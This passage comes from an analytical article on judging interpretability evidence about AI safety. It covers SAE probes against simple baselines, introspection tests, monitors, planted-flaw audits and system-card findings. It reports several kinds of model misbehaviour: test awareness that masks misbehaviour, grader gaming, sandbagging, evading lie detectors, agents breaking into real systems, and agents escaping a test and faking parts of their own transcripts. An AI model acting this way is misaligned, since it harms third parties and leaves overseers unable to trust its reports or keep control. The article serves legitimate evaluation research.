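A verbaliser's wording is partly random, so a company should sample several descriptions and report how often a claim recurs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the text were more likely to be true if they reappeared at neighbouring tokens. If a verbaliser invented a detail independently in 20% of its descriptions, the detail would appear in five out of five only 0.03% of the time. But a detail invented out of a habit learned in training could appear in all five. Training a second NLA from another random start would help expose such habits. Bazzani and Mossing trained three of each design, and results on a test for detecting fabricated information varied so much between runs that they didn't use the test to compare designs.

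An explanation should also help someone predict what the model will do. Karvonen and colleagues (2026) built a large set of test cases by editing prompts and measuring the effect. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Access to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder didn't improve its predictions. The NLA's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

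This result counts against claims that such tools explain why a model did something, though the test has limits. The causes were all in the prompt, where a good reader could find them, and Opus couldn't change any activations. The same kinds of tool do help with planted flaws, probably because a secret word or hidden goal stands out from the rest of the conversation. Success on planted flaws may therefore be weak evidence that the tools can explain behaviour that arises naturally.

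### When a model reports on itself

People can also ask the model why it did something, but its answer may not describe what it computed. For example, Haiku's explanation of how it solved an addition problem was that it carried the 1, which didn't match its attribution graph. A model can produce a plausible explanation by drawing on training data about how people solve such problems.

One way around this is to create an internal state on purpose and see whether the model reports it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, October 2025) found that models can sometimes name a concept researchers have injected into their activations. The prompt doesn't contain the concept, so the model can't have read it there. But an injected "ocean" vector may make the word "ocean" more likely in any answer, so using the word isn't enough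 for an answer to count as a report.

Another test is whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models, each on data about itself and about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so there was no evidence that either had special access to itself, at least for models of this size on this task.

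*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) sets out what could show such a claim to be unfounded. In its experiments, each multiple-choice question came after a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. This raised the rate at which three small models gave that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases. The omission alone doesn't show whether the expert's opinion influenced the explanation, because it could have done so without being mentioned.

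Eftekharizadeh's standard compares an intervention on the suspected cause with a matched control:

specific effect = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control

The researcher builds the control with the same procedure but scrambles the labels that record which answer the expert chose. If the real intervention moves the model's output by 10 units and the control moves it by 7, at most 3 units depend on the expert's choice. In the strongest real case, a direction predicted the expert's choice very well and had a larger effect than a random direction. The scrambled-label control reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of it did not depend on the expert's choice.

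One model passed on a single measure, but that result is weakened because the real and control interventions changed the model's activations by different amounts. Eftekharizadeh treats a failed test as "not established" rather than as proof that the explanation ignores the cause, because the cause could affect the explanation through a route that nobody tested.

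## Comparing interpretability with simpler methods

An interpretability result can pass every test described so far and still reveal nothing that a simpler method couldn't. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a sparse autoencoder feature that distinguished human from ChatGPT texts in a dataset fairly well, though it fired mostly on punctuation. The researchers checked how the texts ended and found that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The feature had exposed a real flaw in the dataset. But an ordinary linear probe, run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, was also most active on punctuation, so anyone using the probe could have found the same flaw.

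The autoencoder led to a correct discovery but wasn't needed for it, because a method that doesn't look for the model's own concepts led to the same discovery. This also makes the autoencoder's success weaker evidence that it had found those concepts.

### What makes a comparison fair

Evaluators should compare an interpretability tool with whatever a competent person would do without it. To detect something, that person might train a linear probe or ask another language model to read the text. To change a model's behaviour, they might write a prompt or fine-tune the model (train it further on examples). To explain an answer, they might start by reading the model's outputs, including any written reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying methods like these first and adding complexity only when they fail.

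The interpretability method and the simpler method need the same labelled examples, similar tuning effort and the same access. If an auditor with a new tool can query the model and search its training data, the auditor without the tool should be able to do both. The test data should differ from the examples used to train the methods in the ways that real use would, since people will disguise harmful requests in ways nobody had thought of when a detector was trained.

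Choosing the best probe by its test score can make a useless tool look helpful. Suppose ten probes are equally good, with a true score of 0.80, and luck typically moves each test score by 0.02. If five are standard and five use the new tool, the best standard probe will score 0.823 on average and the best of all ten will score 0.831. The apparent gain of 0.008 comes entirely from having five more probes to choose from.

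Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this with a procedure they call the quiver of arrows. They picked the best method on separate validation data, first with the new tool among the candidates and then without it, and compared the two winners on the test data:

added value = test score of the winner with the new tool available − test score of the winner without it

### SAE probes on 113 datasets

The comparison used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had made the front page, and activations from Google's Gemma-2-9B. The standard methods were five kinds of classifier that read the activation directly. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes were classifiers that read only the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. Each classifier is scored by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores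 0.5.

With plenty of balanced data, validation picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having SAE probes available slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also brought no meaningful improvement in difficult conditions, whether there were as few as two training examples, very unequal classes or up to half the labels wrong. The researchers had expected features to help more in these conditions, because a probe should need very few examples to find a feature that already stands for the right concept. SAE probes also often did worse than a linear probe when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature that detected the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

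An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes. That study used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the whole-text version, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they also gave the standard probes a good way to combine information from the whole text, so more than half of the apparent wins had depended on a weak baseline.

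*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls these results "substantially more negative" than those in the researchers' first post on the subject. It also warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness. Newer autoencoder designs reconstruct activations better, but across eight designs the upward trend in probing scores was slight and not statistically significant.

### Detecting disguised harmful requests

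In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a more detailed test on a single safety task, detecting whether a user's request to Gemma 2 9B was harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, some disguised with jailbreaks absent from the training data. The test set also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat an alarming text in capitals.

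An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on new kinds of prompt. A probe using about 20 dictionary features did distinctly worse on them, though it did almost perfectly on familiar kinds. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team had expected the feature probe to handle new prompts better, because it would have less room to learn accidental patterns.

Part of the problem was that the dictionary left out useful information. Linear probes trained on the dictionary's reconstructions instead of the original activations scored only 0.0018 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on the new ones. The larger drop, from 0.999 to about 0.95, means the probe ranks a harmless request above a harmful one in about 1 pair in 20 instead of 1 in 1,000. Testing only on familiar prompts would have missed most of this loss.

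Smith and colleagues point out that the comparison was a little unfair to the autoencoder. While inspecting its features, they noticed that one of the best at separating the classes detected question marks. It worked because only the harmless training examples contained questions. The team then cleaned the data before training the final probes. Without the autoencoder, the linear probe might have learned the same shortcut and done worse on new prompts, although the team think they could plausibly have found the problem in other ways.

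It is also possible that "harmful intent" isn't a simple combination of concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect dictionary might do worse than a probe. The result therefore shows that the features were the worse tool for this job, but not that they described the model inaccurately. Together with similar results from other groups, it led the team to put less work into autoencoders.

A linear probe also uses the model's activations, so these results are not evidence against interpretability in general, although people sometimes cite them that way. The probe tested here did extremely well, and the team thought such probes could already monitor frontier models with little compute.

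### AxBench: steering against prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for both detecting concepts and steering towards them. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma models and had a language model write 144 training examples per concept. In the steering test, a judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

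steering score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, and an answer that strongly expresses the concept but ignores the instruction scores zero. For methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers used half of the instructions to choose the best of 14 strengths and reported results on the other half.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
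|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters) | – | 0.615 |
| One direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
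| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The autoencoder scored poorly at detection mostly because the feature was chosen by its published label. Choosing it using the training examples instead closed about 90% of the detection gap to the best method, but didn't improve steering at all. The linear probe was excellent at detection but nearly useless for steering.

A word-counting program that did not use the model's internals scored almost as well as the best-chosen features, probably because texts that a language model writes about a concept tend to contain telltale words. High scores anywhere in the detection column are therefore weak evidence of what the model represents.

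Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They matched features to the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and tuned the strength for each remaining feature. Steering with these features scored almost as high as LoRA did in AxBench, but lower than prompting. This suggests that AxBench's SAE score reflected poor feature selection as well as the quality of the features. But the LoRA score came from AxBench, which used different concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches at a time, so their result is better evidence about a dictionary's best features than about its typical ones.

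Prompting is the right baseline for someone who wants a poem about baseball, though it can seem unfair because companies train these models to follow instructions. It is less relevant when a prompt would defeat the purpose. For instance, telling a model that it isn't being tested may well make it more suspicious. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that simple steering was more effective than more complex methods in Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet. That result supports having access to activations, but not necessarily building an expensive dictionary.

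### When nobody has labels

Probes and fine-tuning need examples of the thing someone is looking for. The case for dictionaries is strongest when a person doesn't yet know what is wrong and so can't supply those examples. Smith and colleagues found question marks, which they hadn't set out to look for, by reading a list of the features that best separated their two datasets.

Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One feature often conflicted with the labels, and the sentences it flagged did tend to be ungrammatical. By majority vote, three language models then classified 25% of the labels as wrong. On those sentences, the single feature was much more accurate than a linear probe trained on the original labels. However, the probe could also find mislabelled sentences, which the researchers noticed only after the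 feature had led them to look.

The advantage of a dictionary may be speed and convenience, since it offers many features to browse, with descriptions already written, while a linear probe gives one direction for one question. For a fair test of discovery, researchers could give two groups the same time and data, one with the dictionary and the other with probes, text search and a strong language model, and count the true problems each group finds. In the planted-flaw audit of Haiku 3.5, for example, a natural language autoencoder did not help agents that could search the training documents.

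An essay called *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers keep only the methods that beat simple baselines, they will select for whatever improves a metric, and understanding will suffer. This is a reasonable worry about how to fund research, since a method that does worse than a simple baseline today may still teach people something about models, which a word counter never will. But it doesn't support a company's claim that its tool makes a product safer, because that is a claim about usefulness. Researchers can test even claims of understanding by comparison, as Karvonen and colleagues did when they tested whether explanations improve predictions.

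### Single neurons as detectors and steering vectors

A trained dictionary should also be compared with the model's own neurons. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons provide as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap tested what neurons could do in practice. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream, so the activation can serve as a detector and the vector as a steering vector without further training.

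Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons in open-weight models, based on the passages that activated the neurons most, automated descriptions and readings from the Jacobian lens. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the models with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

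Someone with good labels should usually train a classifier, while someone without them can do better than a keyword search by choosing a neuron based on its description. However, a language model may have written that description and picked the neuron from the list. The obvious alternative without labels is to ask the same language model to read the text, which in AxBench detected concepts almost as well as the best probes. Matching trained steering methods is also less impressive than it sounds, because most of them did far worse than a prompt in AxBench.

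The neurons may be more useful for comparing two versions of a model. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models trained to have them, including backdoors, where a trigger sets off the behaviour. They also studied models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who looked only at the models' lower test scores could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Both comparisons require the model's parameters from before and after the change, which outsiders don't have for a product like Claude.

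### When AI agents do the interpreting

Companies increasingly give interpretability tools to AI agents, but a capable agent may succeed without making much use of the tool. Suppose an agent finds the hidden behaviour in 12 of 20 models with a tool and in 10 of 20 without it. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −21 to +41, so the tool might help a lot, make no difference or make the agent less successful.

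Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and asked it to explain the parts of six circuits that people had already analysed. The agent could patch activations, inspect attention and write its own prompts. It averaged about 14 tool calls per component, and its explanations often matched the published ones. But the same model did about as well when the researchers gave it a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one go. Letting the agent design its own experiments added little that this test could measure.

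Some of the agreement may not have come from experiments. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) notes, in discussing this work, that Claude Opus 4.1 can recite from memory which heads make up the GPT-2 small circuit for completing "John gave a drink to" and what each head does. Haklay and colleagues found that the model could also infer some other answers from superficial cues. If a task is to complete a sentence with a later year, one can guess without an experiment that some component attends to the year.

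The published answers can be wrong too. An earlier analysis described an attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that disagreed with the published label would have lost marks for what may have been the better answer. Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no human answers, based on whether components thought to have the same function can replace each other inside the model, but they don't think it solves all of these problems.

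Khan and colleagues tried to keep agents from relying on recall by building the test circuits from known programs and leaving out the famous name-completion task. Their best agent correctly described the overall task for 83% of the circuits. However, it also saw examples of each circuit's inputs and outputs, from which a good model can often work out a simple program. The 83% therefore needs comparing with the score of an agent that sees only the examples. Most failures occurred when agents tested their hypotheses, because their plans were incomplete or their code didn't run. An agent's plausible explanation may therefore not have been properly tested.

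*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, which is about finding faults in other AI agents, suggests precautions that would also work here. Researchers can ask the agent for the answer before giving it any access, include combinations of faults that no publication describes, and always report the result obtained without the method. The paper also warns against using one family of language models both to do the work and to evaluate it.

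## Judging interpretability evidence about the safety of a released model

Companies now include interpretability findings in system cards, the reports they publish on a model's abilities and safety tests at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes the company's first use of mechanistic interpretability in pre-release tests. How much weight such a finding deserves depends on how people use it.

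| Use | What the evidence has to show | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a problem | The tool produces leads that other evidence can confirm | Researchers waste time on a false lead |
| Explaining an incident | Changing the supposed cause changes the behaviour, and rival causes fit worse | The company fixes the wrong thing |
| Monitoring a model in service | The tool has a known catch rate and false-alarm rate on real use | Harm gets through, or reviewers face too many false alarms |
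| Arguing that no serious problem exists | The tool would probably have caught the problem, even one of a new kind | The company releases a dangerous model |

The standard of evidence rises from the top of the table to the bottom. When a tool's output suggested during the Opus 4.6 audit that the model's training data was faulty, the researchers didn't need to know the tool's error rate because they could check the data. A claim that a model has no serious flaw can't be checked directly like this, so it depends on how often the tool misses flaws.

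### The tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

Sonnet 4.5 behaved much better than earlier Claude models in Anthropic's tests, but it also often remarked that it was being tested. Particle.news' *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 Often Spots Its Own Tests, Raising Evaluation Questions* reports such remarks in roughly 13% of automated test transcripts. This figure excludes any suspicion that the model didn't write down.

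Anthropic's researchers therefore looked at how the model's internal representations had changed during training. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger and were active on emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these features by steering, Sonnet remarked on being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. The rise in misaligned behaviour from 0% to roughly 8%, described earlier, comes from this work.

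As a way of finding a problem, this was a success, whether or not the 8% is precise.

The 8% is a poor estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in deployment. It may be too low, because steering may have removed only part of the model's awareness of the test, or too high, because steering can disturb a model in other ways. For example, if steering with unrelated vectors of the same length, the usual control, produced misbehaviour in 5% of runs, only about 3 of the 8 percentage points would be due to reduced awareness. The scenarios are also extreme, so even a perfectly corrected rate would apply only to a kind of situation that most users never create.

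The best evidence on how much of Sonnet's improvement was real may not involve interpretability. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, points out that the model also improved in parts of the evaluation that gave it too little context to identify them as tests and that could easily have come up in ordinary use. Apollo Research, which tested the model for Anthropic, cautioned that evaluation awareness could partly explain the low rates of deception it observed. Both views can be right if the improvement was real but smaller than the scores suggested.

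Readers should also check whether an interpretability result affected the decision it is reported alongside. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections it uses for more capable models. In the model's system card, Anthropic bases that choice on capability tests and a comparison with Claude Opus 4.1. Interpretability contributed to the assessment of the model's alignment, but Anthropic does not cite it as a reason for the level of protection.

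### What later system cards add

Anthropic's system cards have since come to include measurements of this kind routinely. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, the company reports that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. The ability to distinguish them is a decoding result, and it is unsurprising because tests differ from ordinary conversations in wording and length as well as in purpose. The effect on behaviour is what matters for safety, and the company was right to report both findings together.

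The card for Claude Mythos 5 has more detail. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, summarises its figures for coding environments in which models are especially likely to game the automatic grader. In about 24% of training episodes there, interpretability tools found signs that the model was aware of being graded, though it almost never wrote this down. In 6% of episodes the awareness was "actively exploitative". It affected how the model presented its work, for example with more hedging, but not the code itself.

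The 24% applies to training episodes in a group of environments that Anthropic chose for their risk, so it is little evidence about customers' coding sessions. People could easily misquote it as the share of Mythos 5's work in which the model secretly thinks about its grader.

Another finding in the Mythos 5 card is harder to judge. Anthropic writes that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's methods for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, shows what such evidence can look like. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and estimated which features most influenced an action. The features had labels such as "security bypass",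 "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

If the evidence for Mythos 5 is similar, the word "aware" overstates it. A feature labelled "security bypass" might be active whenever the text is about getting round security, even when the user has permission. A better test would use pairs of tasks in which the model takes the same action, once with authorisation and once without. If the feature is active only in the unauthorised version, researchers can say that the model represents the difference. They would still need to change the feature to learn whether that representation affects what the model does.

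An earlier Claude system card describes a similar ambiguity in a section called "Internal conflation of roleplay with deception". When a model uses similar representations for playing a role and for deceiving someone, an auditor can't tell from an active "deception" feature which of the two the model is doing.

Lindsey cites the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the newest models in the series, for the finding that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at working out answers without writing down its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases in one of its tests, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Both results are reasons to want tools that read activations, but they don't show that those tools work.

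In 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems.

### Explaining what went wrong

Those incidents are a good test of the second use. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the open internet.

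Anthropic found the incidents by searching transcripts. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which models also had internet access. After finding a fourth incident in that set, the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases as severe.

Anthropic needed other methods to explain the incidents. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* lists three: resampling the transcripts, testing the models outside the original context, and analysing activations. Anthropic concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had recklessly pursued a narrow goal. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) describes explaining away this evidence as motivated reasoning.

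The obvious alternative explanation is that the models believed the prompt. The difference matters because better prompts might correct a false belief but would do less to change a habit of explaining evidence away.

Researchers can combine these methods. Suppose they take a transcript up to the moment before an attack and let the model continue from there 200 times, and it attacks in 120 of the continuations. They then delete the evidence that the target is real and repeat the test, and it attacks in 118. The evidence made almost no difference, but it isn't clear whether the model failed to notice it or noticed it and attacked anyway. If the written reasoning doesn't settle this, a probe trained on other transcripts to recognise when a model treats a system as real might help. If the probe gives a high reading just before the attacks, the model probably noticed. Researchers could then strengthen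 the representation the probe detects and count the attacks again to test whether it can influence the decision at all.

In some of the real cases, we can already learn a lot from the written record. TechSpot reports that Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the system was probably real, while an internal research model stopped after concluding that its target had nothing to do with the exercise. Activation analysis adds most where a model acts without writing down its reasons. The four incidents comprise only seven runs by four different models, so an explanation that fits one of them may not fit the others.

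Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in AISI's own incident, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

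The newer models raise the same question that Sonnet 4.5 did a year earlier. Researchers could investigate it directly by suppressing the models' awareness of evaluation in the same scenario, using unrelated vectors as a control. If the unsanctioned actions returned only when the awareness vector was subtracted, AISI's concern about awareness would seem much better supported.

In OpenAI's best-known incident, in July 2026, AI agents at the company escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The published account of the investigation doesn't use evidence from inside the models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR found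 that they had successfully faked small sections in roughly 7% of those it evaluated.

Henry searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. OpenAI's 51-page report didn't contain them either. METR also couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its researchers couldn't either. The public explanation of the incident therefore depends heavily on what the agents wrote about themselves, which is the evidence they had tried to tamper with. Someone at OpenAI may still have examined the model's activations, since a word search can't rule that out.

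### Watching a model in service

A monitor checks an enormous number of conversations, nearly all of them harmless. A company that wants credit for its monitor should report how much harm the monitor catches and how often it raises a false alarm.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports detection and false-positive rates for a method that doesn't use interpretability. After each reply, Claude answers a short question about whether the conversation is safe. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

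If 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, only about 7% of the flags from a monitor with these rates would be correct, because harmless conversations are far more common. The monitor can still be useful as a first filter. But the 78% was measured against another classifier, so it doesn't account for harm that both missed.

An activation monitor can be worth running alongside a text monitor if it catches cases the text monitor misses, even if it catches fewer overall. If a text monitor catches 80% of harmful episodes and an activation monitor catches half of the rest, together they catch 90%. If the activation monitor catches only what the text monitor already caught, it adds nothing. Its catch rate among the text monitor's misses is therefore the figure to ask for. A company can leave this out while truthfully reporting a high overall rate.

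Google's published score of 0.999 for the linear probe on Gemma 2 9B, discussed in the previous section, isn't a catch rate at a chosen false-alarm rate. It also comes from a test set and a small open-weight model rather than from Gemini in daily use.

Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can still act as a second layer that catches some of what text monitors miss, and the need for one is growing. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's, and AISI found in its pre-release tests that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

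Companies may also be tempted to train a model against its monitor by penalising the model whenever the monitor flags it. In experiments with lie detectors, this sometimes made models more honest, particularly when the detector caught a large share of lies, but in other conditions the models learned to evade the detector. A company that trains this way needs to measure the monitor's catch rate again afterwards.

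### Audits of models with planted flaws

Nobody has a list of the serious flaws in Claude or GPT-6, so nobody can directly measure what share of them a tool finds. Researchers instead plant a flaw in a model and see whether auditors find it.

Anthropic ran the best-known exercise of this kind in 2025. A "red" team trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, a kind of flaw that researchers later used to test natural language autoencoders. Four "blue" teams then investigated the model without knowing its flaw. After an open-ended phase, they were told about one of the model's 52 odd behaviours and had to explain its root cause. Three teams succeeded. The team that failed could query the model but had no access to its parameters or training data.

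Three of the four teams succeeded, but four teams are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If we treat them as independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 19% to over 99%. The result doesn't isolate the contribution of interpretability either, because the successful teams could also search the training data and study the model's behaviour. Every team examined a model that did have a flaw, so the exercise couldn't measure how often auditors would report a hidden objective in a sound model.

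Later exercises have had mixed results. In the audits described earlier, natural language autoencoders helped when agents couldn't search the training documents, and comparing a model's neurons before and after fine-tuning helped to expose planted behaviours. But in a December 2025 game about sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose, neither behavioural tests nor simple internal methods could consistently distinguish sandbagging models from weak ones. Further training reliably restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it also improved some of the weak models, so an auditor could mistake a weak model for a sandbagging one.

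The larger doubt is whether planted flaws resemble natural ones. The reward-model flaw began with documents describing the biases in plain words, so the model had a concept of what it was doing, and a tool that looks for concepts had a good chance of finding it. Anthropic attributed the 2026 hacking incidents to poor judgement about evidence and too much determination to finish the task, not to a secret objective. A feature dictionary could contain every concept involved in such a case without any feature for the flaw itself.

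Researchers can plant flaws in ways closer to how real ones arise. TechSpot describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 environments with vulnerabilities it could exploit. The model learned to attack simulated infrastructure, tamper with its rewards and evade safety monitoring. This resembles a real risk, because an April 2026 review had flagged more than 10% of Anthropic's production environments for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Finding the flaw in a model like this would be better evidence that an audit can catch real flaws than finding a fondness for putting chocolate in recipes. But Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree, and a milder flaw is probably harder to find.

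### How reassuring is a clean audit?

Suppose we estimate, before an audit, that a model has a 10% chance of having a serious flaw, and that the audit raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. Out of 1,000 such models, we would expect 100 to have a serious flaw and the audit to correctly pass 855 of the 900 sound ones.

If it catches 90% of flaws, it also passes 10 flawed models, so 10 of the 865 models with a clean result have a flaw, or 1.2%. If it catches only 30%, it passes 70 flawed models, and 70 out of 925 is 7.6%. In general:

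chance of a flaw after a clean audit = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Here p is the chance of a flaw before the audit, c is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

| Share of flaws the audit catches | Chance of a flaw after a clean result | Chance of a flaw after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 30% | 7.6% | 40% |

The bottom row shows why a weak tool can be useful for finding problems but give almost no reassurance. An alarm raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to 40%, which is well worth investigating, but a clean result lowers that chance only to 7.6%.

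The false-alarm rate hardly affects how reassuring a clean result is. If it were 20% instead of 5%, a clean result from the best tool in the table would leave a 1.4% chance that the model has the flaw, instead of 1.2%. The reassurance depends almost entirely on the catch rate, which planted-flaw audits measure imprecisely. Given the confidence interval from Anthropic's four teams, the chance remaining after a clean audit could be anywhere from about 0.1% to nearly 9%. That range assumes that the flaw is as easy to find as the planted one.

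### The argument that nothing serious is wrong

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the most demanding kind of argument, that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the company's models. Its four supporting claims draw on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the particular training these models received, and the company's alignment assessment. Each claim alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

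Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they don't all fail together. In the example above, two clean audits that each catch 30% of flaws would reduce the chance of a flaw to 5.7% if their misses were independent. If the second audit misses everything the first one missed, the chance stays at 7.6% or more. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, which could weaken two of the four claims at once. A model's ability to recognise tests would distort the current alignment assessment, and the same ability could have made earlier models look safer than they were.

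Even a mediocre interpretability tool could help assess a model's safety, because it may fail for different reasons than a behavioural test does. A model that hides its intentions in what it writes doesn't necessarily hide them in its activations. But researchers usually record those activations during the same tests. If the model recognises a test and never considers misbehaving, its activations may contain no bad intention to detect. The tool would then have to detect a standing tendency to behave differently outside tests, or researchers would have to use it on records of real work.

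### The goal for 2027

In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set the company the goal of using interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In December 2026, Lindsey described a team that had moved away from trying to fully explain neural networks and towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities now include catching misalignment that models don't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

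Anthropic may still be pursuing Amodei's goal despite its change of direction. A monitor can work without a complete account of every mechanism, and developing monitors is arguably a more direct way to detect problems than producing such an account. But if the monitors were not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard, Anthropic had not met the goal by the end of 2026.

It would also be hard to tell when the goal had been met. "Most" implies a share of all the problems in a model, and nobody knows how many there are. Deliberately planted flaws can stand in for real ones only to the extent that they resemble them. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability, and a loosely defined goal makes that risk worse. Even if a tool literally met the goal, by catching 60% of serious flaws with 5% false alarms, the model in our example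 would still have a 4.5% chance of a serious flaw after a clean audit.

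## Who can check the claim, and what a report should disclose

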